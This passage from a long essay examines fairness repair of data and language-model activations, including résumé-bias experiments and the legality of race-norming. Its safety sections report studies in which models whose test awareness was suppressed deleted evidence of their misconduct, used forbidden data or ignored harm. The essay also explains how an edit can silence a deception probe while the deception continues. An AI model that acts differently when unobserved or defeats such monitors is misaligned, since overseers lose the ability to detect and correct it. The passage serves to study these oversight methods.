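In the SAT example, Feldman and colleagues' repair changes two women's scores from 750 and 650 to 625 and 550, so the woman who scored higher still ranks higher. Affine concept editing would give both women and every man the same score, removing the differences within each group as well as the difference between the groups.

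The edit removes all variation along u, but an activation still varies in every direction perpendicular to u. A table with one column would have no variation left, so the employer would have nothing to rank people by. The loss along u matters to the extent that u also carries information relevant to the job. If the gender direction partly reflects experience, for instance, the edit removes that part of the differences in experience, both among women and between women and men.

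Unlike a rank-based repair, the edit needs no group labels when the model is in use. Setting everyone to the same value along u also removes differences in spread between groups. Equalising only the averages would leave those differences, and a nonlinear classifier could find them. But the edit removes differences only along u, and race may also affect other directions.

### What the edit did to interview rates

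Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on the four open models, whose activations they could change. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants. The college column is for the anonymised résumés, in which an alumni network was the only hint of race. The last column gives the change in MMLU score.

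| Model | Meta | Meta, college only | General Motors, top 10% | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.10 |

The paper reports that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The college result is especially useful because the directions came from different prompts and still worked on a subtler signal. It also suggests that the models were responding to race in that test, not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

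The 2.5% ceiling applies to averages over the four instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the third instruction and men by 3.2 points under the fourth, but the average over all four was 0.7 points. The edit increased the gender gap under the third instruction, which had been 3.6 points. Some of this is probably noise, since 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 decisions out of 222.

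The edit also changed the models' acceptance rates. With the bare prompt, where there was little bias to remove, no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. That is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, which interviewed 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Removing a preference for Black applicants should not raise both groups' rates well above 59%.

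Mistral's result looks more like levelling down, because the rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33% while the rate for white applicants hardly moved. This may be the right outcome if the earlier preference for Black applicants was unjustified.

### A less successful edit on smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had tried something similar on two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented applicants to universities and jobs whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. In these tests, Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants. Its bias in the hiring task more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

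Nguyen and Tan edited a subspace of 500 directions out of the 2,048 in Gemma's activations. To find it, they copied one applicant's component in a candidate subspace to another applicant. If the subspace represents race, this should change the decision as if the names had been exchanged. For Gemma, copying in the best subspaces gave the same result as exchanging the names about 85% of the time. They then replaced every applicant's component with the average, at one layer and only at the last token. Like affine concept editing, this gives every applicant the same values, but in 500 directions instead of one.

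Averaging the subspace reduced Gemma's bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It reduced Llama's score by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring. Deleting the subspace worked better for Gemma in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant, which produced a perfect bias score of 0.

These reductions are smaller than those of Karvonen and Marks, but the two papers measure different things. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every profile on which the decision depends on race, so opposite changes cannot cancel. In the hiring task, averaging reduced the gap between Gemma's highest and lowest group acceptance rates from 7.5 to 1.5 percentage points. That is an 80% reduction, compared with 38% on Nguyen and Tan's score, and the gap is closer to what Karvonen and Marks measure.

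The more serious difference is how well the edits transfer to other prompts. A subspace that Nguyen and Tan learned from admissions cut the score for hiring by 63%. But when they presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list, averaging reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging in the subspace worked barely better than averaging the entire activation. Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from prompts unlike their test résumés. Their better transfer might come from larger models, simpler directions or editing every layer. Neither paper varies these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

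### Audits from 2026

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused the résumés on seven models but did not test the edit. They automated the search for biases that models leave out of their explanations. The hidden race and gender biases in hiring again favoured Black and female applicants, but by less, about 3 to 5 points. All the models explained their decisions, which tends to reduce bias. Some models did mention race, and Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

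A larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), suggests that racial bias has changed direction over time. It tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, using pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of at most 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Gender gaps in favour of women reached 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap. But the postings gave little beyond the firm, job title, place and date, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked nearly fair until the prompts became more detailed. The audit is therefore only weak evidence that newer models no longer need correcting.

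### Whether equal interview rates amount to removal

Résumé pairs measure something narrower than removal. Isley and colleagues define the bias in such a test as

average of h(male version) − h(female version)

where h is the model's score and the two versions come from the same application. This can be zero because the model ignores gender, or because it favours men on some applications and women on others. It also covers only the cues that the researchers changed.

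Passing the paired test also does not show that real groups would have equal selection rates. Both versions of a résumé have the same experience, whereas women and men who apply may differ on average in experience or in gaps between jobs. A model could treat every pair identically and still fail the four-fifths rule on a real pool of applicants. An edit that passes the test has removed the influence of a name, which is much less than full repair of a table achieves.

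A model can also approve applicants of different races at nearly equal rates while still representing race internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that an unedited Gemma-3 12B approved 27.13% of mortgage applications with Black names and 27.27% of otherwise identical ones with white names, yet its activations differed by race. When Tripathy and Buckmann added a large multiple of the average difference at certain middle layers, almost all of the approvals they tested for white names became refusals. The multiples went up to 40, far beyond anything a name would cause, so the experiment shows that the model could use the information about race, not that it normally does.

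Karvonen and Marks say they were trying to neutralise race and gender in decisions, not to erase every trace of them from the model. They did not report whether a new probe, linear or nonlinear, could find either attribute after the edit. An experiment by Simai and colleagues gives some reason to check. They used ordinary vector addition to switch the gender of the words that Llama 2 7B preferred, and succeeded 92.6% of the time. New probes then recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. Affine concept editing should leave less of this information in the model, because it sets everyone to one value instead of shifting them, but how much less it leaves in the hiring test is unknown.

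The hiring test is also limited. Its résumés come from one industry, and most of its prompts describe the company in more detail than the job. It covers two races and two genders, and it measures racial and gender gaps separately even though each résumé appears in all four combinations. A model that favoured Black women and white men equally over everyone else would show no gap on either measure.

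## From protected attributes to unwanted behaviours

Race and gender are unusually convenient targets for an edit. Researchers can change the name on a résumé, leave everything else alone, and know which version belongs to which group. Developers would also like to suppress behaviours that have no such switch, such as deception. Data repair and activation editing share a template, so one might hope that what works for a protected attribute will also work for a behaviour. That argument needs five premises:

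1. The behaviour has a representation in the model's activations, and researchers can label examples of it.
2. Making the labelled sets of activations alike removes the behaviour's influence on what the model does.
3. The edit leaves wanted abilities and wanted conduct intact.
4. A map fitted in the laboratory still works in deployment.
5. Someone can check the result without relying on the measurements used to design the edit.

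Each premise has an equivalent in data repair, and each equivalent has failed in at least some cases.

### Labelling a behaviour

Group-aware repair goes wrong when people's group labels are wrong, and behaviours are often harder to label than people.

The most favourable evidence concerns reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it efficiently enough to run in real time. Reward hacking often leaves traces, such as an opened answer file, so researchers can label many examples without guessing at motives.

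Other labels are only proxies for the behaviour. The honesty vector in the earlier example came from prompts that told a model to be honest or to lie, so its labels record which instruction the model was given. A model that lies without being told to may have quite different activations.

Averaging adds noise even when the labels are right. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, point out that the average activation over a set of example texts mixes in unrelated concepts, and that a few tokens can dominate it. They instead give more weight to the texts that best express the concept. To find those texts, they write two endings for the same sentence, one with the concept and one without. For example, a woman looks out of a window and sees either a giraffe or a cloud. They then estimate how much more the model would favour the giraffe ending if a given text had counted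 slightly more in training.

Transport maps weighted by these estimates outperformed unweighted ones at reducing toxicity, introducing chosen objects into text and increasing truthfulness. But someone still has to write the endings, which is easy for an object such as a giraffe. It is harder for deception, because the choice of endings would largely determine what the edit treats as deceptive.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

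Developers test models in invented scenarios before releasing them. A model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than in real use, which makes the test unreliable. Several research teams have therefore tried to suppress this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, and measured how the model's behaviour changes.

The problem has the same form as the hiring problem, except that the two groups are now tests and real tasks. The aim is for the model's later layers to treat them alike. But tests and real tasks differ in many legitimate ways, so nobody tries to match their whole distributions. Researchers usually subtract a vector instead, which does not by itself make the two distributions match.

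The most detailed public account is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on its tests of that model. Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. The researchers took one vector at a time and pushed the model's activations away from it at every token.

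The main experiment used 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a gap in the logging. Without an edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. All 14 edits made it mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 of the 100 situations.

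To check whether any strong push would have this effect, Anthropic pushed along ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. This is a good control for the autoencoder features, but a weaker one for the four prompt differences, because Anthropic did not scale those to a common length.

The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that offered an opportunity to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, which could be chance. It stayed at zero on a set of prompts about financial crimes. Even with the most effective edits, the model misbehaved on the honeypots less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this need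 not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

These results count against the second premise in one respect, because all 14 edits would have looked successful if the only measure had been how much the model talked about testing. In a further analysis of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, with no edits applied, four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features evidently have some influence, but most of the variation in the model's behaviour has other causes.

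One reason may be that later layers make little use of some features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report a preliminary finding in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change a model's behaviour.

Nobody knows how a commercial model would behave if it did not recognise the test, so there is no known right answer to compare its behaviour with. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a model for which the right answer was known. They trained it on documents that described it as using Python type hints (notes in a program about what kind of value each variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, then reinforced this behaviour with further training. A steering vector then made the model write code in tests as it did in deployment.

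The vector came from the model as it was before any of this training, so evaluators may not need examples of the behaviour they are looking for. This makes the result the strongest evidence for the second premise. But type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers trained into the model, and awareness of tests may affect an ordinary model's behaviour in less orderly ways.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's awareness of being tested barely changed its measured bias towards self-preservation, while increasing that awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper interprets the first result as a sign that test awareness had not distorted its measurements by making the model behave better. This may be right, but words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unedited model's responses, so there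 may have been little awareness to suppress.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from awareness of being tested. This significantly affected their safety behaviour, but the effects differed between models, so evaluators cannot measure the correction on one model and apply it to another.

### What else an edit changes

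Full repair of the German credit records hid people's ages but left the classifier no better than guessing. Side effects in language models are usually milder and harder to notice. Gaintseva and colleagues warn that ordinary steering often disturbs features unrelated to its target.

Some of the disturbance depends on which features are targeted. Anthropic's 14 vectors included features labelled "fantasy / fiction" and "imagination and illusions". Pushing a model away from those could plausibly make it worse at understanding a novel, and counting honeypot failures would not detect this.

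Anthropic also adjusted the strength of its edits by hand, looking for the largest visible effect that did not seriously damage the text. It left garbled transcripts out of the analysis. Long conversations needed weaker edits than single prompts. The company calls for more systematic ways to set the strength and assess the damage.

In one transcript, the edited model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. When the unedited model misbehaves in such scenarios, it usually reasons about the decision. Anthropic suggests that the edit either made the model take every available action without considering the ethics or impaired its reasoning. In either case, the transcript is weak evidence of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do if it believed the situation was real, because the edit may have made the model more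 careless instead of less suspicious.

Steering can also have side effects when the target sounds harmless. Bowne-Anderson's *Overview* summarises Anthropic's findings on the emotion representations of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively, while negative ones made it more cautious. A developer who steered a model towards cheerfulness might therefore also make it more reckless, and MMLU scores would probably not show this.

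The same operations can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### New inputs and new versions

A data repair can go wrong when the applicants change, but steering often fails even on inputs of the same kind as those used to fit it.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) fitted each vector on 250 examples of a behaviour and tested it on 500 others. It measured how far steering moved the model's preference between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. The average moved in the intended direction with every style of prompt used to build the vectors, but between 29% and 43% of individual examples moved the wrong way. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half of the examples did.

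An average can easily hide the examples that steering makes worse. If steering raises the scores of 60 examples by 3 points and lowers the scores of 40 by 2, the average rises by 1 point even though 40 examples got worse. That might be acceptable for a writing style, but for deception, a developer would want to know which examples got worse.

Researchers can predict some of these failures. A vector works better when the differences between paired activations, one with the behaviour and one without, all point in roughly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed vectors from larger and larger subsets of the examples and compared each with a vector computed from 500 examples. For easily steered behaviours, even small subsets tended to give nearly the same direction as the 500-example vector, while for the others the direction kept changing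 as the subsets grew. A developer can run this check before deployment, but passing it does not guarantee that the vector will work on every input.

Further training can also change the effect. When Anthropic repeated the honeypot experiment on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the edits increased misbehaviour more than in the final version, sometimes to a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4's. But Hua and colleagues' vector still worked after later training, and Makarov's toxicity maps still worked after the model was compressed. An old map therefore has to be tested again whenever the model changes.

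Evaluation awareness makes such tests harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Developers normally fit and test an edit on invented scenarios, so if a model's activations differ between those scenarios and real tasks, the edit could work in every test but fail in real use.

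### Deception

In data repair, ideally nobody can predict the protected attribute from the repaired features. The same result would be harmful for deception, because nobody could detect it from the network's edited representations.

A bank might use a language model to screen 1,000 emails, of which 100 are fraudulent. If an edit succeeds in giving the activations for fraudulent and honest emails the same distribution, the model must flag the same share of each, by the same argument that guarantees equal hiring rates. If it flags 10%, it catches 10 fraudulent emails, misses 90, and wrongly flags 90 honest ones.

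A model also needs the concept for its own honesty, because to avoid misleading someone it has to recognise that a statement is false and that the listener would probably believe it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when the developer asked it to in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and it judged the harm to be low. Erasing the model's distinction between true and false would turn such lies into mistakes and leave the reader just as misinformed.

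In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" made the model behave worse in automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and judges the responses. Someone who wanted a less deceptive model might have chosen to suppress this feature because of its label. In one scenario, the unedited model refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, the edited model kept a mine at full production while arsenic poisoned people downstream.

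Single transcripts vary from run to run, but the average concern score also rose, by more than it did with random features. The model mostly misbehaved by complying with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Even so, the experiment shows that a representation of something suspicious can help restrain a model.

The right target is therefore conduct given the concept. When a situation offers an opportunity to deceive, the model should recognise it and decline. In symbols, the developer wants

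P(model deceives | opportunity to deceive)

to be close to zero, while the model's activations continue to distinguish situations that involve deception from those that do not. This is closer to repair within strata than to full repair, because it compares only cases that are alike in a legitimate respect.

Whether an edit can do this depends on the examples. Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the situation involves fraud and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the model is about to deceive and 0 if not. One researcher compares deceptive replies about fraud with honest replies about the weather. The difference between the average activations is (1, 1), which mixes the concept of fraud with the act of deceiving. Another researcher compares deceptive and honest replies to the same fraudulent situation and gets (0, 1). Each researcher then deletes the activation's component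 along the direction they found.

| Case | Before the edit | Weather comparison | Same-situation comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply, no fraud | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Honest reply about fraud | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Deceptive reply about fraud | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The weather comparison makes the deceptive case look as if there were no fraud, and halves the fraud signal in the honest case. The same-situation comparison removes only the intention to deceive.

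In real activations, an intention to deceive might not have a direction of its own, or might have a different one for each kind of deception. Matched examples are also hard to collect from a model that rarely deceives. If researchers instruct it to lie, the labels again describe the instruction instead of the model's own conduct.

Specific acts are easier to label. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. It presents these cases as anchor points that developers can use to measure similar failures. An edit fitted to cases of altered records might not reduce coaching, but two people checking the records would usually agree on whether the agent had altered them.

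### When an edit silences the probe

A repaired data set can pass an audit and still permit unfair decisions if another classifier can detect something that the auditor's predictor missed. This kind of failure is more likely with activation editing, because researchers often fit the edit and the probe to the same examples, and sometimes use the probe's direction for the edit.

Suppose that two entries of an activation are both 1 when a model is about to deceive and both 0 otherwise. A probe reads the first entry, and the model's later layers read the second. If an edit sets the first entry to 0.5 for every input, the probe gives every input the same score, as if the deception were gone, but the model deceives as often as before. The edit leaves the developer worse off, because the probe can no longer detect deception.

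This can happen unintentionally when a team tries many edits and keeps the one that looks best on the probe. If none of 20 edits changes the behaviour, but each has an independent 5% chance of stopping the probe from detecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look successful.

One reply is to train new probes on the edited activations, with labels taken from what the model did next. In the example, a new probe would find the second entry at once. The new probes should also cover later layers, and ideally someone other than the edit's designer should train them. This catches crude failures, but a concept can survive in a form that the new probes also miss.

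Methods that do not use probes can help. To look for awareness of tests, Anthropic compared the scores that two versions of a model gave to each possible next token, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 0, this gives the new model, and with α = −1, the old one. At α = 1, a token that scored 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one scores 4. The amplified version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified honeypots as tests more often than the ordinary version, and often earlier in its reply. This suggests that the ordinary model had some unstated awareness of tests. There is no particular reason to expect that an edit fitted to suppress a probe's signal would also defeat this comparison.

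Conduct is the most important thing to test, and testing it requires no theory of the model's activations. But the value of behavioural tests depends on their scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Anthropic likewise withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, the company explains that the model probably recognised the scenarios as tests even when it did not say so.

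Suppressing a model's awareness of tests is supposed to solve that problem by making the tests trustworthy, but evaluators would already need trustworthy tests to know whether the edit had worked.

Another reply is to edit only when a detector fires. Makarov lists this as an existing form of steering, called conditional steering. Its main benefit is fewer side effects. Suppose a model deceives in 1 response out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 responses, the system edits 1,094 and leaves the others unchanged. It misses 5 of the 100 deceptive responses, and 999 of its edits are false alarms. The detector has to read the activations before the edit changes them, or the edit may stop it from firing.

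Once a detector works that well, a developer could also use it to block the response or send it to a person, without editing the model. Invisible edits also cause problems, as Anthropic found in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when users asked Claude Fable 5 for help building highly capable AI, Anthropic initially planned to limit the model's effectiveness without notifying them, using methods that included steering vectors. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and such requests now go visibly to an older model. When steering is secret, a user who gets a poor answer has no good way to tell whether the model was steered or merely wrong.

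### Reading activations without changing them

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it does not change the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

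The descriptions need to be confirmed because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer one reads.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring activations. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may also catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that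 inspect activations directly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned towards practical work. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

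Monitors can also lose their value if developers train against them. Dubach worries that rewarding a model for activations whose descriptions look harmless would teach it to satisfy the reader. The monitor would then have the same defect as the probe in the two-entry example, even though nobody had edited the activations.

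## Whether repair is itself unlawful discrimination

In the SAT example, full repair turns a score of 500 into 437.5 for a woman and 625 for a man. An American employer who adjusted hiring test scores this way would break a law that Congress passed in 1991, after public employment offices had spent years adjusting scores by race in much the same way. Lawyers disagree about whether that law, or any other, forbids repairing other kinds of data. The federal government's position has changed sharply since 2025.

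### Race-norming

From 1981, the US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, promoted a system in which state offices referred job seekers to employers using the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests of mental and manual skills. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so referring people by raw score would have had a disparate impact. The system instead converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming, and the offices made referrals by percentile. In an example from *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent 2020), a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile of white test-takers and a Black candidate at the 83rd percentile of Black test-takers.

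Quantile repair, like race norming, first calculates a person's rank within their group, but it then converts that rank back into a score. A higher rank always gives a higher score, so an employer who hires from the top of one column of repaired scores picks the same people as an employer who uses race-normed percentiles. Repair is broader because it can adjust every numerical column in a table, and it can also move scores only part of the way to their fully repaired values.

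In 1989, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that race-norming continue. Its main argument was that the errors of an imperfect test fall more heavily on the group with lower scores, even if the test predicts performance equally well for everyone.

Suppose two groups' average test scores are one standard deviation apart, scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance within each group, and the same score predicts the same performance in both. The groups' average performance then differs by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that the cut-off is the higher-scoring group's average score, and that people count as able if they perform better than that group's average worker. Then 60% of able people in the higher-scoring group pass, compared with 23% of able people in the lower-scoring group. Less able people in the higher-scoring group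 also have a better chance than able people in the lower-scoring group, because 40% of them pass.

Setting each group's cut-off at its own average raises the 23% to 62%. It also lowers the average performance of the people selected from the lower-scoring group, from 0.16 standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average to 0.06 below it. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job, but race-norming clearly had a rationale beyond equal numbers.

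The panel did not claim to know whether the practice was legal. Its chapter *Issues in Equity and Law* describes a dispute inside the government. In 1986 the Justice Department told the Employment Service that racial preferences were allowed only as a last resort, to remedy persistent and egregious discrimination by a particular employer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that courts had approved several kinds of score adjustment. One appeals court had approved adding 250 points to minority candidates' scores, on evidence that a written exam underpredicted their performance. But in 1987 other courts rejected a reweighting of three police tests to help women and a fire department's use of separate ranked lists by race and sex.

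The panel also noted that an employer could defend race-conscious hiring as part of an affirmative action plan, but the Employment Service was not the employer. A company that sells repaired data or hiring software today is in a similar position.

Section 703(l) of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, now forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter the results of, employment related tests on the basis of race", colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent notes that the ban applies even to an otherwise lawful affirmative action plan. He also cites a 2001 appeals court decision that treated adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, or equalising the racial groups' average scores, as race-norming. On that reading, even the simplest repair, which only matches averages, is unlawful when applied to hiring test scores.

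Courts have allowed one kind of adjustment, for physiological differences between men and women. In 2016 an appeals court accepted a fitness test that required 30 push-ups of men and 14 of women, because it considered the two standards equally demanding. That justification would apply to few of the columns in a hiring table.

### Liability on both sides

Employers have a legal reason to repair data because the law prohibits more than deliberate discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and aptitude test requirements, the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they are related to job performance.

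Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Under the statute, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

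In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than the others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The 118 firefighters in Feldman and colleagues' experiments took these exams. Firefighters who had done well, most of them white, sued for disparate treatment and won. The Court held that an employer may take such a race-based step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap was not enough, and the city would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

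*Ricci* makes the 80% rule a poor guide to when data should be repaired. Failing the rule may show that an employer needs to justify its practice, but it doesn't show that the employer would lose a disparate-impact suit. A program that repairs the data whenever the ratio falls below 0.8 acts on much less evidence than the Court required of New Haven.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) added to the difficulty. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money. The case did not concern employment, but the Court criticised racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as too broad or arbitrary, and required any use of race to have an end point. Group-aware repair by race needs such categories and continues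 for every new applicant as long as the groups differ.

### The case against repair, and the replies

The argument against repair is that a group-aware map gives two people with the same recorded value different repaired values because they belong to different groups. This looks like a clear case of disparate treatment.

*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that not every use of race is discrimination. Employers may lawfully collect racial data, recruit more widely to diversify their applicants, and redesign a hiring process that has unfair effects. Some corrections to an algorithm are similar. If supervisors rate Black workers lower than equally productive colleagues, a developer can leave those ratings out of the training data. White applicants lose an advantage, but they were never entitled to an evaluation based on biased ratings.

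Kim also describes a health-care program that used patients' medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program gave them less help. Predicting chronic illness instead of cost greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of predictive power. Finding this problem requires looking at race, but the corrected program applies the same rule to every patient.

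These are good replies to a general attack on fairness research, but they don't show that classical repair is lawful. Even Kim, who offers one of the fullest defences of race-aware algorithms, concludes that transforming people's scores by racial group to equalise outcomes, as Feldman and colleagues proposed, probably violates the law.

A challenger must also show that repair caused the harm. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Kim argues that the legal question is what would have happened if the designers had ignored race, so changing the race entry in a program's input is the wrong test. The designers might have chosen different training data or a different kind of model, and even a new random sample can change who gets selected. There is therefore no single neutral model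 that can be used to determine what rejected applicants would otherwise have received.

This argument is plausible for a complicated model that uses race in training, but weak for repair. The employer has the original scores, and anyone can compare the decisions with and without the repair. Suppose the cut-off in the SAT example is 600. The repair lowers a woman's score from 700 to 587.5, so she fails. The employer would have hired her without the repair, and would have hired a man with her original score, so she can prove causation by Gorsuch's comparison or by Kim's.

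Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about firefighters who had studied for an announced exam and justifiably expected the city to use the results. Future applicants have no such claim to an employer's old hiring formula. This reading supports an employer who redesigns a test before anyone takes it, which the *Ricci* majority said was permissible. It gives much less support to a map that takes each applicant's score and changes it according to race, even if its purpose is good.

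Bent accepts that a race-aware constraint on an algorithm may need a special justification. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987) allowed voluntary affirmative action plans that addressed a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. Bent argues that a carefully limited constraint could qualify, and he recommends reassessing it continually so that it lasts no longer than the problem it addresses.

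Such a plan must still comply with section 703(l), whose ban applies to "employment related tests". Bent thinks this wording does not cover a program that makes predictions from a range of existing information. Title VII elsewhere uses the broader phrase "employment practice", the law on disability discrimination lists tests separately from "other selection criteria", and the 1991 debates in Congress concerned adjusted scores on aptitude tests. On his reading, the ban would not stop an employer with a valid affirmative action plan from requiring a school grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants.

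The textual argument is reasonable, and Kim also thinks that a program based on résumé data might fall outside the ban. But the argument has limited scope, because many employers use programs to score coding exercises, recorded interviews or aptitude games, all of which look like tests. An employer who repairs a column of aptitude scores before giving it to a model has also adjusted test scores, regardless of how the model uses them. Even outside the ban, employers are still subject to Title VII's general prohibition on disparate treatment.

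Public employers must also comply with the equal protection guarantee. A court will uphold a government's racial classification only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Bent considers demographic parity the most vulnerable fairness criterion, since a court could easily see it as a quota. Classifications by sex face a less demanding test, so a city may more easily defend a correction that helps women than one that helps Black applicants.

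### Hiding the attribute when the decision is made

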